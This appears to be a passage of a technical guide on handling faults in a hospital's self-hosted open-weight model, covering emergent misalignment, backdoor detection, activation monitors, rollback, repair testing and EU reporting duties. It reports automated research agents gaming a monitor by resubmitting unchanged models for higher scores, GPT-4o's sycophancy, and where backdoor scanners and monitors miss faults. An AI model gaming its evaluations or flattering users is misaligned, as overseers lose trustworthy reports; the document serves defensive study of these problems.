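The clearest evidence that harmful content matters comes from Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They paired dangerous and safe answers to the same questions about extreme sports. They then trained four models on 1,000 questions with the dangerous answers and, separately, on the same questions with the safe ones, three times each. Models trained on the dangerous answers gave misaligned answers to general questions 7.4% to 26.4% of the time, depending on the model, compared with at most 0.46%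 for those trained on the safe answers. Only the answers differed in the training, so this was in effect a swap test on the data.

Researchers haven't settled why the effects spread. One likely reason is that training adjusts features the model already uses for many topics. Kaplan cites Galichin and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly a model uses its existing features instead of creating new ones. Training that makes a model more reckless about medicine could therefore do the same for money. Nghiem and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. They tracked seven traits in models trained on four datasets, and a single direction accounted for 78.6% of the variation. Movement along it mainly meant becoming less harmless, less helpful and more power-seeking.

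Giordani, also cited by Kaplan, argues that fine-tuning weakens existing alignment instead of teaching bad behavior. That would help explain why benign data can do damage, but not why data containing dangerous answers does so much more. Fine-tuning may both weaken alignment and teach bad behavior.

If swapping the adapter changes the model's failure rate, hospital staff can look for the responsible training data by training new adapters with and without a suspect batch of examples. They should train several of each, because two training runs on the same data can give different results.

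### Hidden triggers in downloaded weights

A backdoor is a behavior that someone has trained a model to show only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary testing will probably miss it, because the model behaves normally on all other inputs. Researchers have recently proposed several ways to look for backdoors.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that gets a model to reproduce fragments of its training data and searches them for likely triggers. Khilar's *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) explains how to compare a fine-tuned model's weights with those of the published base model and look for tokens that the changes affect unusually strongly. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai's *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) proposes training a public model to imitate the suspect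 model's activations on ordinary prompts, then looking for other prompts on which the two models still differ.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to compare detection methods. The best method tried thousands of tokens and ranked them by how often they brought out the unwanted behavior. *SpecGuard* (2026) instead checks live messages. A second model predicts what the main model will write, and unusually poor predictions suggest that a message contains a trigger.

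| Method | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Found 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of 13 clean ones, by Matsuoka's account | Works best when the trigger always produces the same reply |
| Khilar's weight comparison | Named part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | Counts only two small models, and an attacker who knows the method can defeat it |
| Haselhorst and colleagues' activation comparison | Ranked suspicious prompts with a score of 0.40 to 0.91 on eight backdoored models; random order scores 0.17 to 0.31 and a perfect ranking 1 | Gives prompts to investigate, not a verdict |
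| Hughes and colleagues' token ranking | Put the trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17 | The researchers had included the real trigger among the candidates |
| *SpecGuard* | Only 0.0% to 0.3% of messages with a trigger looked normal | Misses more when a trigger works only sometimes, and often flags short replies |

The best results come from small samples. Finding 14 of 14 backdoors is compatible with missing up to 19% of similar ones, and flagging none of 13 clean models is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 21%. Most tests used backdoors that researchers had planted, and a real attacker may use a different kind. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor of their own, they found only weak signs of the memorized training data that the scanner relies on.

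A token that makes a model misbehave isn't necessarily a backdoor trigger either. Hughes and colleagues found that some models misbehave in response to many unrelated tokens. One model was meant to label messages as safe or unsafe, but 97% of random tokens made it label harmful messages as safe, so the real trigger didn't stand out. They conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor, although a model that misbehaves so easily is suspicious in itself.

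A scan can still help investigators decide what to check first. Suppose they put the chance of a backdoor at 10% because the hospital's copy came from an anonymous account. If Microsoft's scanner misses 5 in 41 backdoors, a clean scan reduces that chance to between 1% and 2%, provided the backdoor resembles those in the tests. It would then be better to start with the adapter.

### Reading activations

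An operator who holds the weights can also measure traits inside the model. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as "evil". Nghiem and colleagues extended the idea to honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, acceptance of correction, flattery and confidence.

To find the direction for a trait, they give the original model five system prompts that encourage it and five that discourage it, each with 30 questions. They average the activations in each group of 150 and calculate

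d = (h⁺ − h⁻) / ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

Here h⁺ and h⁻ are the two averages, and dividing by the length of their difference gives d a length of 1. After fine-tuning, they run 115 neutral prompts through the model and measure how far its average activation has moved along each direction:

shift = (h after − h before) · d

A statistical model then uses the seven shifts to predict the share of misaligned answers. The researchers tested it on 468 snapshots from training runs on three new datasets, counting a snapshot as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. The monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous snapshots (1.8%) and wrongly flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). A version with a single persona vector missed 3.7% of the dangerous snapshots and wrongly flagged 25.5% of the safe ones. If 5% of the hospital's new adapters were dangerous, 72% of the seven-trait monitor's alarms would be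 correct, compared with 17% of the single-vector version's.

Those error rates apply only under conditions close to those used for calibration. Without recalibration, the monitor missed every dangerous snapshot of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Recalibration reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. The monitor also failed, even after recalibration, when a model was already misaligned before the training began. The hospital would have to train some deliberately harmful adapters to calibrate its own monitor, and it should keep them well away from the patient service. Nghiem and colleagues haven't tested the method on deliberately hidden backdoors.

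Activation readings can show a change in a model that doesn't appear in its answers. In Kaplan's experiments, Qwen's readings moved steadily as the share of harmful training data grew, while its answers with reasoning turned on stayed almost the same.

A feature or weight associated with a failure isn't necessarily its cause. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models trained to switch from English to French or German after a harmless trigger. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but didn't control the switch, while suppressing certain others could stop it. In Khilar's results, restoring every weight that the method had scanned to its original value left the backdoor working 97% of the time. By the definition used here, those weights weren't a cause, even though they revealed the trigger. Investigators should suppress a suspicious feature and measure the failure rate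 again before concluding that it's the cause.

### Acting without a single root cause

The hospital can make patients safer before it identifies a single root cause. Matsuoka analyzes attacks in which no single part is catastrophic. A dormant instruction might sit in the weights or in memory, a later message might activate it, and a tool might then carry out the harmful action. Matsuoka looks for cut sets, groups of controls that together block every path to the harm. The hospital could require a pharmacist to approve every dose and have a gate outside the model check every booking. These controls would help whether the fault lay in the adapter, a leaflet or a hostile message. The reasoning applies equally to accidental faults, but the analysis is theoretical, and Matsuoka found no public record of an attack that followed the whole path.

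Critics could object that this excuses weak investigation. "Several factors contributed" is an easy conclusion for a team that wants to close the case. A fault nobody understands may also recur in a way the controls don't cover. Pharmacist approval depends on tired people noticing errors, so it may fail more often as the model gets worse.

The objection is a good reason to decide separately when to resume the service and when to close the investigation. Staff can resume the service when tests show that the failure rate is acceptably low, but they should close the investigation only when they can account for most of the rise. Suppose the rate rose from 0.1% to 1%, and restoring the old adapter reduces it to 0.4%. The adapter then accounts for two thirds of the increase. A named person should keep looking for the cause of the rest, and the incident report should give the number of replays behind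 each figure so that others can judge how firm the conclusion is.

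## Rollback and repair

Once staff have found the cause of an incident, or at least controls that limit it, they can restore safe service by rolling back to an earlier configuration or repairing the current one. Rolling back is usually faster, but it helps only if an earlier version lacks the fault, and an operator with no vendor may not have such a version.

### What a rollback restores

A rollback restores every part of the system to a single earlier recorded configuration. Several other repairs are easy to confuse with it.

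| Action | What changes | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Every part returns to its recorded state | Staff restore the whole January configuration |
| Patch | One part changes, which creates a new configuration | Staff add a line about methotrexate to the system prompt |
| Filter | The model stays the same, but a separate check blocks some replies | A rule holds back replies that contain "methotrexate" and "daily" |
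| Retraining | Further training produces new weights or a new adapter | Staff train an adapter on corrected examples |
| Replacement | Another model takes over | Staff move to a different publisher's model |

Restoring January's full configuration requires less testing than restoring only its adapter, because the full configuration has a record of real use. If staff combine January's adapter with March's prompt and engine, they get a configuration that may never have been used with patients.

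OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a vendor patched a model and then rolled it back. On April 25, 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was too agreeable, validating users' doubts, fueling their anger and urging impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night, which reduced much of the harm, and began a full rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

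When OpenAI rolled back ChatGPT, users didn't have to do anything. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI can't take back from the people who downloaded it. The hospital can roll back its service much as OpenAI did, but its own staff have to keep the old version, notice the fault and make the switch.

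### Faults that survive a restored model

Restoring the weights and adapter won't fix a fault that is somewhere else. If the model's memory contains a false note that a patient takes methotrexate daily, the restored model will read the same note and may repeat the error. An outdated leaflet in the document store would have the same effect, and booking requests already in a queue will go out whichever model is running.

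Deleting the false note may not be enough either. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents* that a deleted record can survive in summaries, cached prompts and embeddings (lists of numbers used to search text by meaning). They recommend linking each stored item to its sources, so that staff can find everything derived from a bad one. Few systems seem ready for this. Of the 435 works they reviewed on agents' stored state, 269 dealt with retrieving it and only 27 offered any kind of rollback.

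*Revisable by Design* (2026) is more optimistic and treats an agent's context and beliefs as data that an operator can always roll back by removing the most recent entries. That works within a single conversation, but not after the agent has copied a false statement into long-term memory.

Restoring all of January's memory would remove the false note, but also every true note written since, including a patient's newly discovered penicillin allergy. The hospital should instead delete the notes it can trace to the fault. According to *RADE*, one advantage of keeping facts outside the weights is that staff can correct them without retraining the model. For documents, CoSAI recommends quarantining the suspect source, removing the bad data and rebuilding the embeddings.

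### Messages and bookings need their own remedies

A rollback changes what the model will do next, but it doesn't undo what the model has already done. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for undoing an agent's action exactly:

1. The system recorded the earlier state in full.
2. Whoever is undoing the action can restore that state without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

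The methotrexate reply fails the last condition once the patient has read it. Deleting it from the inbox wouldn't make the patient forget the advice, and it could destroy a warning sign that a family member might have noticed. Staff have to phone the patient, ask how many tablets the patient has taken and arrange treatment if necessary.

A wrong booking is easier to correct, but staff can usually only compensate for it. *POLAR* (2026) traces compensating actions for AI agents to the "Saga" pattern, which the database researchers Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987. In one recent system, a language model generates the compensating actions when the system plans the task, and the system runs them in reverse order if the task fails. Suppose the model cancels a patient's old appointment, books a new one on the wrong day and sends a confirmation. Staff would send a correction, cancel the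 new appointment and rebook the old one. If another patient has taken the old slot, staff can only offer the nearest free one.

The hospital should cancel the 40 wrong bookings individually. Restoring the midnight backup of its booking system would remove them, but it would also erase every correct booking made since midnight. Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem when they tested ways to recover files that an agent had edited. Restoring the saved copy erased any later changes by someone else. A merge kept both people's changes if they were in separate paragraphs and left overlapping changes for a person to resolve.

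Operators should check how reversible a tool's actions are before connecting it to a model. In Waghmare and Sufi's draft list of 536 tools, 203 can change something, and 115 of those are rated in the least reversible class. These ratings are rough. When Sufi reviewed a sample with the help of AI, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were higher.

### When there is no good version to restore

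The central difficulty for an operator with no vendor is an argument with three premises:

1. A rollback needs a known-good version, meaning an earlier configuration with evidence that it lacks the fault.
2. A fault in the published weights is in every earlier version built on those weights.
3. Without a vendor, nobody has to release a corrected version.

If all three hold, an operator whose base model is faulty has no version to return to and no reason to expect a better one.

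A rollback needs a known-good version, but the evidence that it is good can come from new tests. If the hospital has kept the January configuration, it can run today's tests on it. In the swap test, restoring January's adapter reduced the rate of dangerous answers to methotrexate questions from 1% to 0.1%. If 40 of the 20,000 daily messages concern methotrexate, dangerous replies would fall from one every two and a half days to one every 25 days. January's version is clearly better, but it still gives dangerous answers too often to count as known-good.

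An adapter can suppress a weakness in the base model as well as create one, so the claim about published weights is true of the weights but not always of the model's behavior. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared eight public relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, most of them fine-tuned versions, with that model. On tests of harmful requests, seven were less safe, by 1 to 17 percentage points, and one was 6 points safer. An earlier version may therefore behave well despite a fault in its base model. An operator that has changed base models may also have a version built on different weights.

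When a model has no vendor, by definition no one is obliged to release a fix. A publisher may well release a better model, but it may never have heard of the hospital's fault. The operator does have one protection that a vendor's customers lack, because a publisher that can't recall its weights can't take away the old version.

The argument therefore applies only to faults that show up in every version the operator has kept. Many incidents begin with the operator's recent change to a prompt, document or adapter, and a rollback can fix those. If the fault is in the base model, the operator has to repair the model, replace it or stop using it for the affected task.

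### Three ways around a faulty base model

The quickest option is to remove the operator's adapter and run the base model alone. This helps if the adapter exposes the weakness or makes it worse, but not if the base model gives the wrong dose by itself. Staff can find out which is the case with a swap test in a day. However, the hospital would lose what its training added, such as the names of its clinics and its rules for referring patients.

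Switching to a different model family avoids faults specific to the old weights but brings faults that nobody at the hospital has seen. The old adapter won't fit the new model, so staff have to train another. They also have to write a new chat template and measure a new baseline. The new model might share the old fault, because many small models learn from similar web text or from the output of the same larger models. Staff should run the failing messages on several candidates before choosing one.

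Narrowing the task is the only option that doesn't require a better model. *RADE* recommends "bounded specialization", which means defining where a small model is trusted, watching for requests outside that area and passing them to a stronger model or a person. At three minutes per message, pharmacists would need about two hours a day to answer all 40 methotrexate messages. Answering all 2,000 messages about doses would take 100 hours a day, so it matters how precisely staff can locate the fault. The restriction also depends on recognizing the relevant messages, which can be difficult because a patient who writes "my weekly arthritis pill" may never name the drug.

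### How the repairs compare

The times in the table are estimates for the hospital and leave out testing.

| Repair | Time | What it can fix | Likely side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt change | Minutes | Mistakes the model can avoid when told to | A rule that fits most patients may mislead others |
| Filter | Hours | Replies that match a known pattern | It blocks some correct replies and misses new wordings |
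| Adjustment of activations | Hours, if someone has already found the right direction | General tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests | The model may refuse more harmless requests |
| New adapter | Days | Habits that training examples can demonstrate | Unrelated behavior may change |
| Replacement | Weeks | Faults specific to the old weights | The new model has unknown faults |

Even an obvious prompt change or filter can do harm. A prompt line stating that patients always take methotrexate once a week would be right for arthritis but wrong for the few cancer treatments that use short daily courses. A filter for "methotrexate" and "daily" would block the correct sentence "Do not take methotrexate daily". The blocking rules that AIR's agents write for themselves after an incident need checking for similar errors.

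Microsoft recommends combining fast and slow repairs. In the first hour, staff block known bad inputs and restrict access. Over the first day they extend the blocks to related wordings, and over the following days or weeks they fix the source of the problem. Microsoft regards block lists as triage tools, not lasting solutions. The main risk of a quick patch is that the permanent repair never gets done once the complaints stop.

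The least familiar repair is adjusting the model's activations. Much as Nghiem and colleagues find directions for traits, Han and Takahashi find a "safety direction" by comparing a well-behaved base model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They then build a small weight patch that pushes a model's activations along that direction. The patch needs no training, works on any fine-tuned version of the same base model and is easy to remove.

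The patch raised the average safety score of the eight Llama relatives by 8.5 points, more than the 4.9 points by which they had trailed the base. General knowledge and refusals of harmless requests hardly changed. Safety also improved in a family of Qwen models, but those two measures worsened more. Most of the tested models had 1 to 2 billion parameters, with more limited tests at 8 and 27 billion. Han and Takahashi don't claim that the patch resists an attacker who adapts to it.

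At the hospital, such a patch might make the model refuse once again to write false letters for opioids. It probably wouldn't correct the methotrexate error, because training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't teach it correct doses. The side effects could also be large at this scale. If the patch made the model refuse an additional 2% of its messages, 400 more patients a day would go without an answer.

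### Automated researchers

Most operators have no one who can invent a new training method. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do that work. They chose ten common failures, including deception, flattery, invented facts and obedience to planted commands, and paired each with an open-weight model of about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

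Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a method and wrote a short paper explaining it. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agents shared their findings before trying again. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the benchmarks. The score for each benchmark was

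share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

For example, if a model was honest 40% of the time before training and 91% afterward, the method closed 85% of the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method scored zero if it failed to improve even one benchmark.

According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Optimizing for a single benchmark didn't produce a repair that generalized.

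The researchers also collected ideas on seven of the failures from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

Each agent cost about $4 an hour in API fees, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, not including graphics processors and monitoring. Anthropic has released the software for others to use on their own models. A hospital with no research team could therefore afford a search that until recently would have required specialists.

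The hospital would still have to define the failure. No public benchmark covers methotrexate advice in its patients' words, so its pharmacists would need to write several sets of questions that test the problem in different ways, and keep one set hidden from the agents. Benchmarks of a few hundred questions also can't measure a failure that occurs once in 10,000 replies. Because the agents in the study ran on a vendor's model, the hospital should give them invented messages, not real ones from patients.

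It would also need a way to catch bad research. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. The check for lost abilities covered only general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, so it could have missed damage to other abilities. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research can look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. That warning mainly concerns work that is hard to judge, but a wrong dose is fairly easy to judge. An operator without experts should use these agents for faults with clear right answers, and test the results on questions the agents have never seen.

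### Testing a repair

Rerunning the message behind the complaint is a weak test of the repair. If that message fails 1% of the time and the repair does nothing, 100 reruns would still all come back clean 37% of the time. After 300 clean reruns, staff can be fairly confident that the failure rate for this message has fallen, but the repair may have fixed only that wording. The model might now answer correctly about arthritis and still recommend a daily dose to a patient with psoriasis.

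The hospital needs two sets of test messages. The regression set contains messages from every past incident and the baseline questions, and staff run it after each change to check that old faults haven't returned. The fresh set contains messages that nobody used while making the repair, so a repair that only fits familiar examples will fail it. Staff should write a new fresh set for each repair attempt, because failures on the previous one will have guided the next repair.

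Staff should also check what else the repair has changed. *RADE*'s measure, the share of requests whose outcome differs between versions, works well for this. Suppose they run 10,000 logged messages, about 20 of which concern methotrexate. Two runs of the old version give different outcomes on 600 because of randomness, while the old and repaired versions differ on 900. The repair was meant to affect about 20 messages but has apparently changed about 300. If the model now sends those patients to a pharmacist, pharmacists will get 600 more messages a day in normal traffic, which adds 30 hours of work a day.

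Measurements can still miss a fault that people sense. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released it anyway. The company now treats such behavior as a possible reason to block a release. It also believes the problem may have come from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial. The hospital should therefore test the complete repaired configuration and let an uneasy nurse or pharmacist delay its return to service.

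### How many clean replies the methotrexate repair needs

While staff work on a repair, the hospital can run January's configuration and have pharmacists answer the methotrexate messages. An engineer might then train a new adapter on corrected examples. The daytime limit for potentially fatal advice, calculated earlier, is one in 2 million replies. By the rule of three, verifying on ordinary traffic that the new adapter meets this limit would take 6 million replies without any such advice, or 300 days.

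Testing only the affected messages makes the task manageable. Methotrexate messages are 0.2% of the traffic, so one dangerous reply in 2 million overall corresponds to one in 4,000 among those messages. The hospital needs 3 × 4,000 = 12,000 clean replies to methotrexate questions, which its servers can produce in under 15 hours. If the automatic checker catches only 90% of wrong doses, the hospital needs about 13,300 clean replies. January's adapter would fail this test because it would give about 12 dangerous replies in 12,000.

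The calculation assumes that the fault affects only methotrexate, and it allots the whole limit to that one drug. The questions must also vary as much as real ones do, so thousands of different messages are much better than a hundred repeated 120 times. Passing the test provides good evidence about methotrexate but none about warfarin.

A staged release can then catch faults that the tests missed, while few patients are exposed. CoSAI recommends restoring service in phases, with set criteria, approvals and closer monitoring. The hospital could use three stages of three days each.

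| Share of traffic | Replies in three days | Upper bound on the rate if none is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 1 in 200 |
| 10% | 6,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 50% | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

In the smallest stage, nurses can read all 200 replies a day before patients see them. Later stages have to rely mostly on the guard model, so their real bounds are somewhat weaker. January's configuration should stay ready to restore throughout, because the repair may also need to be rolled back.

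Requiring no harmful replies at all in the last stage would reject many good repairs. A version that gives one harmful reply in 20,000 has half the rate allowed by the hospital's general limit, but it has only a 22% chance of producing 30,000 clean replies. A longer watch period that allows a few failures is fairer. If staff find at most 10 harmful replies in 170,000, or eight and a half days of full traffic, the upper bound on the harmful reply rate is still about 1 in 10,000, and the same version would pass 76% of the time. Any potentially fatal reply should end the trial immediately, whatever the count.

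Microsoft advises setting such closure criteria in advance for each watch period. Topics that come up rarely need a longer period. At 40 methotrexate messages a day, a fault that affects 0.1% of them has a 30% chance of not appearing in a month. Pharmacists should check every methotrexate reply before it goes out for at least 75 days, by which time the chance of such a fault not appearing falls to 5%.

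## Whom to tell when there is no vendor

When a model has a vendor, a customer can report a fault to the vendor and expect it to warn everyone else. Without one, the operator must itself notify the people its model has harmed so that they can protect themselves, report to an authority where the law requires it, and warn others who run the same weights. If the model gives medical advice, for example, patients need to know the same day which advice to ignore. An authority can wait days for a fuller account, and other operators can do little without the exact version and a way to test for the fault.

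### Telling patients

Suppose March's adapter caused the methotrexate fault and the hospital discovers it 60 days later. At 40 methotrexate messages a day and a 1% failure rate, about 24 of 2,400 replies were dangerous. Pharmacists need about 40 hours to read them all, and they should phone each affected patient as soon as they find the dangerous reply. The caller should mention that an AI model wrote the advice, because the patient may have other replies from the same system. Meanwhile, the hospital can send a short message to everyone who asked about the drug, asking them to check their dose with a pharmacist before the next tablet. The message shouldn't state a dose, because the correct dose varies by patient.

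### What the EU AI Act requires after a serious incident

The Act distinguishes a system's provider, which develops it or has it developed, from its deployer, which uses it. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A methotrexate error would count if taking the drug daily put the patient in intensive care, but not if the patient noticed the error and took nothing. The hospital's own definition of an incident covers both cases.

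Under the EU AI Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer of a high-risk system that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities (the national regulators that check products). If the deployer has reason to think that normal use of the system presents a risk, it must suspend that use. If it can't reach the provider, it takes on the provider's reporting duty. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours, and treats a provider that hasn't answered in that time as unreachable.

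The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report an incident within 15 days of the provider or deployer becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, which affects people in several EU countries. The first report may be incomplete.

Under Article 73, the provider must also inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Under the draft guidance, changing the configuration or editing log files counts as an alteration. Swap tests on a separate copy should be safe, but a rollback changes the live configuration, so the hospital should preserve the failing configuration and inform the authority before rolling back. It can stop the model immediately, because Article 26 requires stopping a dangerous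 system.

### When the provider is the hospital itself

The instruction to inform the provider makes sense only when the deployer and the provider are separate organizations. Under Article 25, quoted in EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name or trademark on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

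The hospital hardly needs these rules, because it built its own system around a bare model. The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* makes an organization the provider if it develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name. If the system is high-risk, the hospital is both provider and deployer, so it has no separate provider to inform. The publisher of the weights has a different role, as provider of a general-purpose model, and Article 26 doesn't tell deployers to inform it. The first outside body the hospital informs is therefore the authority.

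For a hospital that builds a system only for itself, reporting under Article 73 is the safer choice, because Article 26 applies Article 73 to deployers with no separate provider to inform. A lawyer could still argue that the hospital has nothing to report, since Article 73 covers providers of systems "placed on the Union market" and the hospital may never place its system on a market.

Fine-tuning rarely makes an operator the provider of the general-purpose model as well. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that happens only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The law firm Freshfields explains the fallback for operators that can't find out or estimate the original figure. For most models the threshold is then a third of 10²³ arithmetic operations, and for models with systemic risk it is a third of 10²⁵. Training takes about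 six operations per parameter for each token. If the hospital trained its adapter on 9 million tokens, it used at most

6 × (9 × 10⁹) × (9 × 10⁶) ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ operations

The lower threshold is nearly 70,000 times this figure. So an operator can be fully responsible for a system under the Act without being responsible for the model inside it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the Act to give new providers more right to outside help. The original provider of a system must tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it must also agree in writing on the information and assistance the supplier will give. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt from that agreement unless the component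 is a general-purpose model. These duties would give the hospital something close to a vendor, but a publisher is unlikely to negotiate with thousands of downloaders, and the hospital would have nobody to sign with if its copy came from an anonymous account.

### Which dates apply

As of December 2026, most of these duties don't yet apply. Articles 25 and 26 take effect on December 2, 2027 for listed high-risk uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, the same postponed dates as the Act's logging rules. Sources disagree on when Article 73, which covers incident reporting, takes effect. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives August 2, 2026, the Act's general starting date. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the two later dates in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* and still lists the Commission's guidance as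 a draft. The later dates make more sense, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until then either.

Systems already in service on those dates stay outside the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A private hospital could therefore run today's system for years with no duty to report under the Act. Replacing a faulty base model would probably count as a significant change and end that exemption, which unfortunately gives operators a reason to patch a model they ought to replace.

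If a model that advises on doses counts as a medical device, the Act requires reports only of fundamental-rights violations. Injuries fall under the medical device rules, which already apply.

### Rules on data breaches

Other reporting rules can already bind a hospital. The first two below are European, and the third is the US rule for health data.

| Rule | What triggers it | Whom to tell | Deadline |
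|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A security breach that exposes, alters or destroys personal data, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk | The data protection authority, and the people concerned if their risk is high | 72 hours for the authority; no undue delay for the people |
| NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity | A significant incident at an essential or important organization, which can include a hospital | The national response team or authority | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month later |
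| HIPAA Breach Notification Rule | Improper use or disclosure of unsecured health information | Patients and the federal health department, and the media if more than 500 residents of one state are affected | 60 days at most, except that the department can receive breaches affecting fewer than 500 people once a year |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's 72 hours to 96, so operators should check the current text.

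These rules concern data, not the quality of advice. The methotrexate reply triggers neither the GDPR nor the HIPAA rule, because nobody saw information they shouldn't have. If the model had copied one patient's test results into another patient's reply, both rules would probably apply, even if the advice was correct. The 40 wrong bookings altered patients' records, but the GDPR applies only if a date-format error counts as a breach of security.

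Having no vendor makes little difference here, because the duty falls on the organization responsible for the data, which is the hospital.

### Warning others who run the same weights

The hospital should run the failing messages through the base model without the adapter before it warns anyone. If the fault disappears, only the partner clinics that received the adapter need a warning. If it remains, every organization that runs the base model may have the same problem, and the hospital doesn't know who they are.

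No register lists everyone who runs a copy of the model. A model-hosting site can count downloads, and some publishers require users to request access, so those publishers have a list of names. But neither record covers copies that people have passed on. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a second US House committee notes that people can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Nobody can recall the copies that people have passed on or adapted.

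The fault is also hard to describe in a standard way. For ordinary software, the CVE program gives each publicly known vulnerability a number, which a scanner can match to the versions an organization has installed. Behavioral flaws have no settled equivalent. A piece of software usually either contains a vulnerability or doesn't, whereas the methotrexate fault occurs at a certain rate. A model that fails on 1% of questions at the hospital might fail on 0.1% or 5% under another operator's system prompt, so two operators could report the same weakness without realizing it.

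A useful warning would include the hash of the weights, the settings, the test questions, the failure rate and the number of replies used to calculate it. Other operators could then run the questions on their own configurations. The existing reporting channels suit different kinds of fault.

| Channel | What it can do | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher | Confirm the fault, warn users and release a better model | It may not answer, and it can't change existing copies |
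| The model-hosting site | Show a warning on the model's page, or remove a malicious file | People who already have the file may never return to the page |
| MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems | Help others recognize and block a method of attack | A wrong dose that no attacker caused doesn't fit |
| AI Incident Database, a public archive of harm involving AI | Keep a lasting, numbered record of the event | The number identifies an event, not a flaw in particular weights |
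| The CVE program | Number a vulnerability in the inference engine or other software | Most bad behavior that comes from the weights doesn't fit |

If a methotrexate fault comes from the base model, the hospital should contact the publisher and post on the model's page, then submit the case to the AI Incident Database. If the inference engine caused the fault, the hospital should tell the engine's developers first, because they can fix it for everyone who installs the update.

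Two papers propose better channels for reporting flaws. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls for standard flaw reports, legal protection for people who report in good faith, and a shared system that passes each report to all the companies it may affect. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosures* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) suggests an independent panel to decide whether a reported behavior is a flaw. The panel would help if a publisher responded to a report by saying that nobody should use its model for dosing advice. Both proposals work best when a developer is willing to respond, and an operator of abandoned weights can't count on that.

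A public list of warnings, indexed by the hashes of the affected weights, would need less cooperation. The hospital already hashes its files every night and could check those hashes against the list at the same time. Fine-tuned and quantized copies have different hashes, so the list would miss them unless operators also recorded the hash of the original model.

### The case against publishing everything

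Security researchers often give a software maker about 90 days to release a fix before they publish the details of a flaw. For a model with open weights, a fix may never come, and even if it does, old copies will keep running. Anyone who publishes the exact wording that makes a model cancel every appointment gives attackers a method that may work for years against operators who never see the warning.

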